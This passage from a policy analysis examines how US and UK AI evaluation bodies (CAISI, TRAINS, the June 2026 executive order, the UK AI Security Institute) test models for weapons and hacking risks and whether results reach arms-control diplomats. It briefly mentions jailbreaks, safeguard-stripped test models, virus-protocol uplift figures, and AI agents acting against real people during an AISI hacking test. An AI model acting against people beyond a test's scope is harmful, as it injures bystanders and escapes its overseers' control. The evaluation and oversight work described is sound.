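TRAINS has grown under a second administration, which suggests that its members find it useful. They lend it staff and facilities, and would probably have left if they got nothing in return. But the growth is weaker evidence than it looks, because an agency can join a task force by sending one person to its meetings, and TRAINS doesn't seem to have published any joint assessment under its own name.

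The release of Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026 exposed some of the limits of TRAINS. The Institute for Progress describes a hasty response in which the White House set up a new interagency task force within days. CISA still had no access to Mythos weeks after the release, even though it had belonged to TRAINS from the start and the main danger was hacking. TRAINS isn't to blame for all of this, because Anthropic had restricted the model and TRAINS exists to test models, not distribute them. But membership didn't guarantee that an agency would have what it needed in an emergency, so a small State Department office would be unwise to rely on a seat in TRAINS alone to get a chemistry result before a treaty meeting.

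### Lutnick's mandate and the AI Action Plan

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he would turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) was hostile to the old institute, with complaints about censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". But the weapons work continued almost unchanged. The center was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

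The list no longer included models' ability to act on their own. New duties included studying foreign AI systems for hidden weaknesses and comparing American and rival models. Lutnick set no deadlines and didn't say who should receive the results. He listed agencies the center should coordinate with to design and run evaluations, including the Pentagon, Energy, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies, but not the State Department.

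Lutnick said the center would collaborate regularly with other parts of the Commerce Department, including the Bureau of Industry and Security, which oversees American chemical plants' duties under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). The bureau was more likely included for its export controls on AI chips than for its treaty work. Still, if the center found that a model was unusually good at planning the synthesis of a nerve agent, the bureau's treaty staff would know why that mattered to CWC delegations in The Hague.

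Trump's AI Action Plan followed on 23 July 2025. CAISI counts seventeen taskings in it. They include checking Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, helping the Pentagon's research agency with work on understanding and controlling AI, and publishing guidelines for other agencies to use in their own evaluations of AI systems. CAISI was also to evaluate national security risks from the most advanced models with their developers. According to Cybersecurity Dive, this task was a response to warnings that such models could help people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons of mass destruction.

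Several taskings require the center to share what it learns. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), as reproduced by AGORA, calls for collecting and distributing intelligence on foreign AI projects through the intelligence agencies, the Energy Department, CAISI, the National Security Council (NSC) and the White House science office. It also has the center convene federal agencies and researchers at least twice a year to share what they have learned about evaluations. The first tasking doesn't name the State Department, but nothing in the second would exclude an arms-control official. Those meetings are about methods, so a diplomat would learn more about how to interpret results than about the latest results. That would still help someone who has to decide what "significant uplift" means.

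The online outline of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* puts national security evaluations and biosecurity in its part on international diplomacy and security, alongside exporting American AI to allies and countering Chinese influence in international bodies. The plan evidently connects the weapons-related evaluations with foreign policy, though mainly with competition.

Agencies also have no legal duty to take the actions the Action Plan recommends. The Institute for Progress notes that the plan is a "should" and not a "shall." Biden's memorandum had firmer wording and real deadlines, but they did little good once he had left office. The Action Plan had the support of a sitting president, which probably counts for more in practice than firm wording.

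### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements build on earlier partnerships, whose terms the center had renegotiated to fit Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased leading models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

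Developers frequently give the center versions of their models with some or all of the safeguards removed. Testers want these versions because they learn little about a model's capabilities when it refuses to answer, and somebody may later find a way around the refusals. Sharing such a version is risky for a company, so the practice suggests considerable trust in the center.

The agreements also support testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across the government may take part and give feedback through TRAINS. Lutnick had told the center to lead unclassified evaluations. Less than a year later, its agreements allowed weapons specialists to test a company's unreleased model in a classified environment, without the center moving to the Pentagon or the Energy Department. This weakens the argument that testers have to belong to a security department to do sensitive work. The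 argument could still hold for nuclear testing of models, because the Energy Department was already leading those tests.

A test first benefits the developers, who can fix problems before release, and the agencies whose staff took part. Very few of the 40 evaluations appear on NIST's list of the center's news. A diplomat outside those groups can read a published report on a DeepSeek model, but would probably have to ask to learn anything about an unreleased American one. The center might hesitate to answer, because it depends on the companies' goodwill, and a company that agreed to help the government understand its model may not have expected the results to appear in a statement at a treaty conference.

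### Money and people

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), from members of Congress, reports that NIST as a whole received $1.85 billion, including $55 million for its AI research. The Institute for Progress counts about $15 million for CAISI by including part of a loan from a government technology fund.

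Mahmood counted 20 to 30 full-time staff at the center, fewer than two for each of its seventeen taskings. The staff also had to carry out Lutnick's instructions, negotiate with companies and chair a task force. The center's budget had stayed flat while its list of jobs kept growing.

*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that the administration asked to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, partly for testing chemical and biological threats. The same request would have cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing that CAISI could use more money and found it hard to recruit experts who could earn far more elsewhere. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman whose bill would give the center $20 million a year, thought it would eventually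 need close to $100 million.

The 2027 request is close to the $26 million cost of what the Institute for Progress calls a "limited" CAISI. That version could run its main tests on new models, including tests for chemical and biological weapons, but would leave many secondary taskings undone. The Institute's full version would cost $84 million, which includes $10.2 million for sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry.

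Briefing is one thing that suffers. The Institute found that policymakers rarely get briefings on advanced AI because the government has too few experts to give them, and that those they do get are usually "high-level and sanitized". So the State Department may hear little from the center for the same reason that other departments do, and a larger budget might help diplomats as much as a new instruction would. The weapons laboratories are much richer, which could reasonably count as another reason to move the work to the Energy Department, but the laboratories would have no more reason than CAISI to spend their money on briefing diplomats.

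### Who receives results, and who clears briefs

The State Department is absent from these arrangements, but any department that reviews a draft treaty brief can add a finding to it. The center's results could therefore still reach the brief if the people who receive them also comment on treaty papers.

| Instrument | Who receives results | Does a recipient clear treaty briefs? |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 memorandum | The president, the national security adviser, developers, and other agencies "as appropriate" | The adviser's staff help settle disputes over briefs; the State Department would get results only if somebody thought of it |
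| TRAINS | Member agencies | Yes, at the level of departments, but the offices named are not the treaty offices |
| June 2025 mandate | Nobody named, though it lists agencies to coordinate with | Yes, several, including the bureau in Commerce that handles the CWC |
| AI Action Plan | Intelligence agencies, Energy, the NSC and the White House science office, for intelligence on foreign AI | Some do, but this tasking isn't about weapons tests |
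| May 2026 agreements | Developers, and evaluators in TRAINS | The same as for TRAINS |

At the level of whole departments, the State Department's old list of agencies to consult about chemical and biological treaties overlaps surprisingly well with TRAINS. Defense, Commerce, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services are on the list and were in TRAINS from the start. The list also includes the intelligence agencies, one of which, the NSA, was in TRAINS. Only the White House and the Agriculture Department were on the list but missing from TRAINS.

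But these departments are enormous. Within the Pentagon, NIST names the AI office and the NSA as part of TRAINS, not the office that manages treaties. The health department's member is a medical research agency, and a treaty paper might well go to a different office.

Suppose a draft brief for a BWC meeting states that current AI models give novices little help with dangerous pathogens, and a TRAINS test has just shown otherwise. The draft goes to the Pentagon's treaty office, the health department and Commerce. Any of them could correct it, but only if the official reading it happens to have heard about the test from a colleague on the task force. None of the five instruments gives anyone the job of connecting test results with treaty briefs. That seems most likely to happen through the national laboratories, some of which both test AI and advise arms-control negotiators.

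Both administrations connected the center with weapons scientists without moving it. They could have used the same tools to connect it with diplomats, by adding the State Department to a distribution list or asking for a paper before each treaty meeting. This didn't happen on its own partly because TRAINS runs on contributions, and the State Department has no laboratories, secure computers or AI testers to contribute. It mostly needs results from the others. It could offer the testers a calendar of meetings and a sense of which claims other governments are making, but an agency short of chemists and computing power won't find that very attractive.

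Paying CAISI for evaluations might work better. The Institute for Progress points out that the Economy Act already lets other agencies do this. The State Department could use the Act to commission a short assessment of AI and biological weapons for the BWC's 2027 review conference, without waiting for a new presidential memorandum or a seat on the task force. The arms-control bureau would need some money in its budget and an official who knows about CAISI.

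## Does moving tests to security agencies help diplomats? The United States since June 2026

Until mid-2026 the Commerce Department's center led most of the testing, and security agencies lent it experts. In June President Trump put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber defence agency CISA in charge of a new set of classified tests, and gave NIST an advisory role. People who want security departments to do the testing would expect this change to bring results closer to the officials who write treaty briefs. Events since June offer only partial evidence of whether it does, because the new tests cover hacking and the arrangement is six months old.

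### Before the order

Mythos, the model Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April, seems to have changed White House officials' views on testing. By early May officials were considering a plan for the Pentagon to test AI models that federal, state and local governments use, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). The White House Office of the National Cyber Director discussed the risks with technology companies and their trade groups. The Pentagon comments on treaty briefs, so the plan might also have helped diplomats, but nobody seems to have proposed it for that reason.

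The center was losing influence in the same weeks. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became the center's head. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. The center then announced its May agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but soon had to take the announcement down while the White House worked on its order, a source told Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).

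### What Executive Order 14409 requires

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. The text in the Federal Register gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to do two things.

They first had to build a set of classified benchmark tests to measure models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to choose a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model is over the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

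The other job was to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A developer can ask the government whether an unfinished model is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer can also work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, which get the model early so that they can fix their defences. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, not from the public release as news reports often say, so the government sees a model first, then the partners, then everybody else. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. The order rules out using this part of it to create a compulsory licence.

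NIST has a small role. The three agencies must consult the Commerce Secretary, through NIST's director, and two White House officials. The order doesn't mention the center. Ilona Cohen, a lawyer who worked in the Obama administration, told Axios that people would ask whether its role was "being reduced or simply redefined". Consultation could mean that NIST's testers, who have years of experience, help design the benchmarks, or only that NIST gets a quick look at a draft. The agencies don't have to consult the State Department, which could take part only as one of the "other agencies" they may coordinate with as appropriate.

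The order is also vague about who receives the results. The agencies are to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". Senator Budd's office took this to mean that the NSA's director decides when to share. The sentence about the director's decision more naturally refers to which models are covered. On either reading, the order does not name diplomats as recipients.

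For arms control, the order's biggest limit is its subject matter. The words "biological", "chemical" and "nuclear" don't appear in it. A new model that was unusually good at helping a novice grow a pathogen but mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold, and the framework would give the government no early access to it. That combination is probably uncommon, because leading general-purpose models tend to be strong at many things at once, so the government may still get early access to most of the models that matter for biology. But the access comes with conditions on use and disclosure, so the NSA might need a company's consent before it could let a virologist at a national laboratory use the model.

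The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares covered models to the sensors and lasers listed under the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which governments coordinate export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. Arms-control officials would find the idea familiar, but the order gives them no role in applying it.

### Are these the right security agencies?

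The NSA is an obvious choice for testing hacking ability, but its partners are less convincing. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, noted in June that CISA had lost a third of its staff and had gone without a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office. The White House was also proposing to cut another $700 million from CISA's budget. The order came with no new money, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources the agencies would have for building benchmarks. The NSA may be richer and better staffed than the Commerce Department's small center, as security departments are supposed to be, but CISA hardly fits that description.

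The order doesn't give a role to the Energy Department either, though its weapons laboratories are the best argument for moving tests to security agencies. But three days later a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, directed the Energy Department, the Pentagon, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence to help companies protect their models and data centres. Agencies also had until October to create a partnership with AI companies to share intelligence on threats and attack models in joint tests. Those tests could cover weapons, but the memorandum is mostly about using AI in national security work and protecting it from spies.

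Supporters of the security view can therefore fairly object that Trump never tried their proposal. They wanted weapons scientists to judge AI models' answers about weapons, but the order assigned codebreakers and the Treasury to judge the models' hacking abilities.

### The reported halt to publication

On 9 June Amrith Ramkumar, citing unnamed sources, reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that administration officials had told the center to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while agencies carried out the new order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the article, which named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials behind the instruction. The officials worried that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The center could still test models and work with other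 agencies. Some officials thought the order had given a new group work that the center was already doing.

Later accounts provide limited independent confirmation of the *Journal*'s article. Budd's June letter relies on it, and an August letter from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, partly does too. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, telling the *Journal* that AI policy was "a whole-of-government effort".

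The center was publishing again within weeks, whatever officials had ordered. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July but quotes a stock market value from 17 July, so it presumably came out later. It examines a Chinese model that anyone can download. The model answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models the center tested, but much more often than American ones. The test measured whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether its answers were correct. A BWC delegation could learn from the assessment that the model refuses too little, but not how much the model would help a novice.

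On 23 July the center and Britain's institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model (UK AISI / CAISI (2026)). The assessment covers only hacking. The model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts.

The GLM-5.2 report also gives results for American models for comparison. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on a test of writing software attacks, against 21.4% for GLM-5.2. The testers had switched off the filters the American companies put around their models, so the scores reflect close to full ability. The administration evidently didn't object to publishing some figures on American models' hacking skills. But for biology, the report compares only how often models refuse and how much detail they give.

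The most likely explanation is that officials stopped or delayed reports devoted to American models and let work on Chinese models continue. Khanna (2026) complained that the center had also stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, and asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to provide a justification by 1 September for blocking the reports.

This selection matters for diplomacy because only published reports reach a delegation without anybody having to send them, and delegates can hand only those to another country. In Geneva, an American delegate could cite a Chinese model's weak refusals. The Chinese delegate would surely ask for the same tests on American models. The American could point to the charts in the GLM-5.2 report for refusals, but would have little from that summer on how much help an American model gives once somebody gets past them.

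Since the order, the center's public output has been more useful for chemistry and biology than one would expect from the halt. It includes work with Scale AI, the company behind the DualChem chemistry test, and NIST's draft guidance on measuring uplift.

| Date in 2026 | Publication | What a delegation on chemical or biological weapons could take from it |
|---|---|---|
| July | CAISI on GLM-5.2 | How readily the model answers sensitive biology questions, but not whether it is right |
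| July | UK AISI / CAISI on Kimi K3 | Nothing directly, since the tests cover hacking |
| October | DualChem, by Scale AI with the center | How much models help people answer chemistry questions, and how unreliably they refuse |
| November | NIST's draft guidance on uplift | What to ask when somebody claims that a model gives uplift |

All four came from the Commerce Department's center or its partners. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the company could build similar tests in any subject the government cared about, which would give the government "a true governmentwide testing capacity". So the civilian center remained the main public source of treaty-relevant evidence after the security agencies took over the hacking tests.

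It managed this with unstable leadership. Chris Fall, who took over after Burns, left in July after about three months. Khanna's letter describes the departure first as a resignation and later as an ousting. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head. A State Department official who wanted a regular arrangement with the center would have had to start again with a new person twice between April and August.

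### The August framework

A White House official said on 3 August that the voluntary framework was finished on time but wouldn't describe its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Staff went over it with companies the next day. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as cybersecurity assessments, so the framework doesn't seem to have widened the order's scope to biology or chemistry.

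The White House had still not published the framework by mid-October. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that outsiders would not learn the criteria, the trusted partners or even which companies the government had invited. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the progressive Center for American Progress, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

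For diplomats, the most important unknown is whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists this among the points that secrecy has left unsettled. The White House's request in September, which made Britain's institute lose 17 days of access to new American models, suggests that officials at least want American agencies to test them first. That would make joint findings harder to produce. Britain and the United States were able to test Kimi K3 together within a week of its release because the developer was Chinese and planned to let anyone download it. If joint tests of American models have to wait, two allied delegations preparing for the same meeting may have no shared evidence about the models most people use.

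The Federation of American Scientists makes the more technical criticism that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. This slightly overstates the director's power, since the Treasury and CISA help set the threshold. But the director alone makes the final decision, and the other two can't match the NSA's expertise.

The Federation would add outside assessors from federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure buildings, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies' money. The agencies would keep the final decision. NIST would also publish the qualifications for becoming a trusted partner. The proposal should make the results more accurate, and an American delegation could trust them more. Foreign delegations would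 gain much less, because assessors with security clearances can't show them the evidence either.

*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, makes a reasonable case for the order. It argues that a government benchmark that can detect when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold is a "sturdier foundation" for reviewing models than Biden's 2023 order. If somebody developed a clear threshold for biology, a negotiator would also find it easier to use than a paragraph of qualified scores.

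It is also sensible to keep a test's questions secret, but the results can still be published. Scale withheld DualChem's questions and published the average scores. The NSA could presumably publish average scores for a few broad measures, although a precise account of which attacks a model can carry out would help criminals.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a task force on 4 October and called it the Super Intelligence Force because he prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*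 (2026).

*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries, and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks. The reports include the head of the personnel office among the members, but not the Secretary of State, whose department represents the country abroad, or the Commerce Secretary, whose department had tested AI models for nearly three years. The lists may be incomplete, and the Force could invite either secretary.

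The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the members also agreed to commission the president's science advisers to study AI risks. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, "biosecurity and dual-use applications", and the control of models.

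This study is the most promising of the year's changes for arms control, because it brings biology into a process that had been almost entirely about hacking. It will come too late for the BWC meetings in December, but if the advisers keep to the Force's timetable, the State Department would have it well before much of the preparation for the 2027 review conference. Its value to a delegation depends largely on what the advisers take "biosecurity" to mean. A study of laboratory safety and of screening orders for synthetic DNA would be useful at home but would give a delegation little information about uplift. The advisers would probably need the center's test results, so the Commerce Department may matter to the study even without a seat on the Force.

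Michael's own project could also produce something relevant. He is to build a system through which AI companies warn the government early about break-ins, hacks and jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. If somebody used a jailbreak to get serious help with a nerve agent, the Pentagon might hear about it within days. But Michael's office handles technology, and a different part of the department manages treaties, so the warning would still have to be passed on.

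### A new name and a possible regulator

By late October the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) mentions an executive order directing agencies to replace the words "artificial intelligence", which is the likely reason for the new name. The center's work doesn't seem to have changed, and the center still lists biosecurity and chemical weapons among its subjects. The name may cause minor confusion abroad, where diplomats and other countries' institutes still talk about AI.

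Several bills proposed in Congress in 2026 would put a regulator for advanced AI in the Commerce Department, reversing the direction of the June order. The four senators who compared possible hosts in 2024 had also settled on Commerce. A regulator could require tests that the center can now only request, and the White House would find a law harder to set aside than a voluntary agreement. The Congressional Research Service advises Congress to consider whether voluntary cooperation is still enough, given the security concerns.

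A regulator could also be more cautious about sharing, because companies would be compelled to give it information and would expect strict limits on who saw it. Congress could address this by requiring the regulator to send the Secretary of State an unclassified summary of its findings on chemical and biological weapons before each treaty meeting. The requirement would take a sentence or two in a bill and would work equally well if Congress chose the Energy Department instead.

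### Whether the findings came any closer

None of these changes gave the State Department a published right to receive test results, though it may receive some privately. The Secretary of State sits on the National Security Council and can ask for a classified assessment, which officials with clearances could read. Intelligence agencies and the Pentagon also comment on treaty briefs, so their staff now have more chances to correct mistakes about AI. But the assessments they hold under the June order concern hacking, which neither the BWC nor the CWC covers. The State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats, which follows cybersecurity, would have more use for them than the officials who write briefs for Geneva and The Hague.

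The evidence is therefore weak on whether weapons laboratories would serve diplomats better than the Commerce Department does. It counts more heavily against the idea that results reach diplomats once a security agency has them. The order's section on testing names six officials who must lead the work or be consulted on it, and none is from the State Department. People who design a testing system around hacking have little reason to think about the BWC, whichever agency they work for.

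An American delegate preparing for the BWC session that opens on 7 December could read DualChem's results and NIST's draft on uplift, both of which involved the Commerce Department's center. The agencies the June order put in charge have published nothing comparable on biology or chemistry.

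## Can a science-ministry institute work within the security system? The United Kingdom

While the United States gave its newest tests to security agencies, Britain kept its testers in a civilian institute and tried to connect them with its security agencies. The AI Security Institute (AISI) belonged to the science department from November 2023 until July 2026, when a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department and moved the institute into his own office. The British case therefore provides more than two and a half years of evidence about an institute in a science ministry, and a few months about what changes when it moves.

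### From a taskforce to the Prime Minister's office

The institute began as the government's AI taskforce, whose chair reported directly to the Prime Minister, then Rishi Sunak, and to the technology secretary. The government appointed the investor Ian Hogarth as chair in June 2023, and the taskforce became the institute at the Bletchley summit that November. Some of the same people are still there. Nate Burnikell, now one of AISI's directors, was the taskforce's head of safety, according to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*.

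AISI was an ordinary directorate in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), but it had a personal link to Downing Street. Markson reported in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* that the Prime Minister chose Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, as his AI adviser in August 2025. Leung also kept the job at AISI. This appointment is better evidence that a unit in a science department can be heard by the Prime Minister than the letter AISI's directors sent Burnham in November 2026, because the institute had left DSIT by then.

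In July 2026, Burnham split DSIT's work among three departments. Science went to an enlarged business department, digital services to the culture department, and AI strategy and AISI to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government (UK government, *Machinery of Government changes*). *AI to power change at the heart of government* (Cabinet Office, 2026) places AISI in the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The two accounts are probably compatible, because this new office combines 10 Downing Street with the core of the Cabinet Office. Ministers wanted the changes to take effect on 21 July where possible (Markson, 2026, *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*). At the end of November, AISI's website still described it as part of the science department, most likely because nobody had updated the page.

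The institute presumably now answers to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, who attends Cabinet, but the July announcements explicitly put only the new AI Taskforce under Narayan's leadership. Louise Haigh, the First Secretary of State, is the senior minister in the new office under Burnham.

AISI has no statutory basis and is not legally separate from its department. It therefore can't compel companies to hand over models, and Burnham could move it with a written statement. A later prime minister could do the same.

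The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is much larger than its American counterpart. *Director AISI*, a job advertisement from June 2026, puts its staff at about 200, while the US center had 20 to 30 that spring. More than 100 of AISI's staff are technical, and the others work on policy, operations and national security.

AISI's budget is harder to determine. The government's autumn 2026 Budget put £500 million into a package covering testing of advanced AI, cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the previous spending review. AISI's share of either sum is unclear. The advertisement also mentions more than £27 million in research grants to over 60 teams through AISI's Alignment Project. That is well above the $10 million Congress gave the US center for a year, though the grants may run for several years and outside partners supplied some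 of the money.

Dunlop called the reorganisation a mistake in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government, a think tank. Dunlop argued that DSIT had only just recovered from the upheaval of its own creation, and that three departments with wider responsibilities would find it harder to coordinate AI policy than one had. DSIT had taken over the government's cyber directorate from the Cabinet Office in June 2025 so that one department would handle both AI and the cyber security of public services, an arrangement that lasted 13 months.

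Dunlop was mainly worried about digital services and the use of AI in government. The move should harm the weapons tests less, because AISI's partners for those were already in other departments. It may help treaty work a little, because AISI's scientists now have the same employer as the national security staff who help settle disputes over British positions. But a shared employer has not obviously brought NIST closer to the Commerce Department officials who carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC).

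The move doesn't remove the conflict between promoting AI and testing it, either. The Prime Minister's office houses both AISI and the new AI Taskforce, which exists mainly to spread AI through public services and increase growth.

### The turn towards security in 2025

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the institute on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual gathering of foreign and defence ministers, generals and intelligence chiefs. Announcing the change there signalled that the institute's work was relevant to security officials, most of whom would probably have thought of AISI until then, if at all, as a body concerned with chatbots.

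Ten days later, Kyle's statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), listed the risks the institute works on, beginning with the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons. Bias and free speech were matters for other parts of the department. He gave the chair of the Commons science committee much the same explanation in a letter that day (Kyle, *Letter AI Security Institute*, 2025). Kyle had also said in Munich that the institute's work wouldn't change. Its work in chemistry and biology doesn't seem to have changed, since AISI had been testing models in both subjects under its old name.

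The partnerships were supposed to be the real change, and Kyle described nearly all of them in the future tense. AISI "will partner" with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research agency. It would build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and work with the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), a public-private partnership. A new team in the institute would study criminal misuse jointly with the Home Office. What the public can see of these partnerships since then varies a good deal:

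| Partner | Plan in February 2025 | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dstl | Help AISI assess the risks of advanced AI | Statements of intent; no joint test seems to be public |
| NCSC | Lend AISI its cyber expertise | Helped AISI make its own testing more secure in 2026 |
| LASR | Work alongside AISI | DSIT was a member; no joint result with AISI seems to be public |
| Home Office | Joint research on crime, including AI-made images of child abuse | The team's subjects, but not how many Home Office staff take part |
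| Intelligence agencies | Work with AISI as part of "the national security community" | GCHQ's former AI chief ran the institute |

After AI agents acted against real people during one of AISI's hacking tests, the NCSC helped several AISI teams tighten security, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

The strongest evidence of a tie with intelligence is the career of Adam Beaumont, who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the agency that intercepts communications and includes the NCSC. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that he became AISI's interim director when its founding director, Oliver Ilott, was promoted. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026 and that Henry de Zoete, a technology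 entrepreneur who had helped set up the institute, replaced him. Having worked in both places, Beaumont knows whom to call in each. AISI also has people from the national security community in its policy, operations and strategy teams and on its advisory board.

Ministers' answers to Parliament are much vaguer. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the government's modelling of AI risks was adequate. Narayan (2026) replied on 5 March, in *Artificial Intelligence*, that AISI works with "the national security community and government experts". That could describe weekly joint experiments or an occasional meeting. In another answer that day, he presented AISI's work as a complement to the National Security Strategy's plans for AI.

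### Did the security ties scare companies or recruits?

People who want institutes to stay civilian fear that institutes close to intelligence agencies would lose access to models. Britain is the best test of that fear so far, and the early evidence is against it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised continued cooperation in the announcement of AISI's new name. In June 2026, more than a year into the institute's security role, a minister told the House of Lords that it had been among a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The White House caused the 17-day interruption that September.

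AISI's name and partners changed, but it remained a civilian research body with no power to punish anyone. The companies may have cared more about that than about who else its staff talked to. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence of how they would have treated the same scientists working for GCHQ or the Ministry of Defence.

Britain also evidently didn't think that an institute working with intelligence agencies had to follow their hiring rules. In the June advertisement for a director, the duties include leading AISI's work with the national security community and acting as a trusted contact on "highly sensitive issues". The job was open to Irish and many Commonwealth and EU citizens as well as British ones, and it required "security check" clearance, a level below the vetting Britain requires for regular access to top secret material. Some of AISI's staff may well have higher clearance,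 and a director may need it later.

The institute got access to unreleased models, hired a large technical staff and borrowed a director from GCHQ while it belonged to the science department. This is decent evidence against the claim that only a security department can do security work. But nobody outside government can judge how good the institute's classified work was, or whether Dstl's chemists would have done it better by themselves.

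### What AISI has found in chemistry and biology

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of tests of more than 30 models. In chemistry and biology, the testers asked models open-ended questions, had them write laboratory instructions, and checked whether they could help people troubleshoot failed experiments.

The question sets are private, and each has more than 280 questions on topics such as experimental design and laboratory technique. Experts, mostly people with doctorates, averaged 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. Models overtook the biology experts in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best model scored roughly 61% in biology. On questions about fixing failed biology experiments, experts scored 44% and the best models a little over 80%.

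A model that outscores biologists in an exam doesn't necessarily help a novice, so AISI also asked two groups of people without a scientific background to write a protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for recovering a virus. One group used leading AI models and the other had only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

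Diplomats could easily misread that number, because it multiplies the odds of success rather than the probability. Suppose 20 people in 100 succeed with the internet alone. Their odds are 20 to 80, and multiplying those odds by 4.7 means about 54 in 100 would succeed with a model. If only 2 in 100 succeed with the internet alone, the same multiplication gives about 9 in 100. The uplift is 34 percentage points in the first case and 7 in the second. A negotiator who wants to know how worried to be should ask AISI for the share that succeeded in each group.

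A feasible written protocol also doesn't show that someone could carry it out. AISI scores model-written protocols out of ten, and a score below five means that at least one essential component is missing. An AI system does the grading, but the institute had a laboratory try some of the protocols to check that the scores were meaningful. In AISI's internal studies, novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed, though they may simply have been more determined.

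Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes an independent trial with less alarming results, in which novices did the laboratory work themselves. Using models from mid-2025 did not make them significantly more likely to complete all three core tasks, the trial's most demanding measure, but there were signs of a modest benefit on individual tasks, some of which they finished earlier or in fewer attempts. The two results are reasonably consistent if AI helps novices much more with writing a plan than with carrying it out. Both concern models that are more than a year old, so neither reliably shows what a novice could do today.

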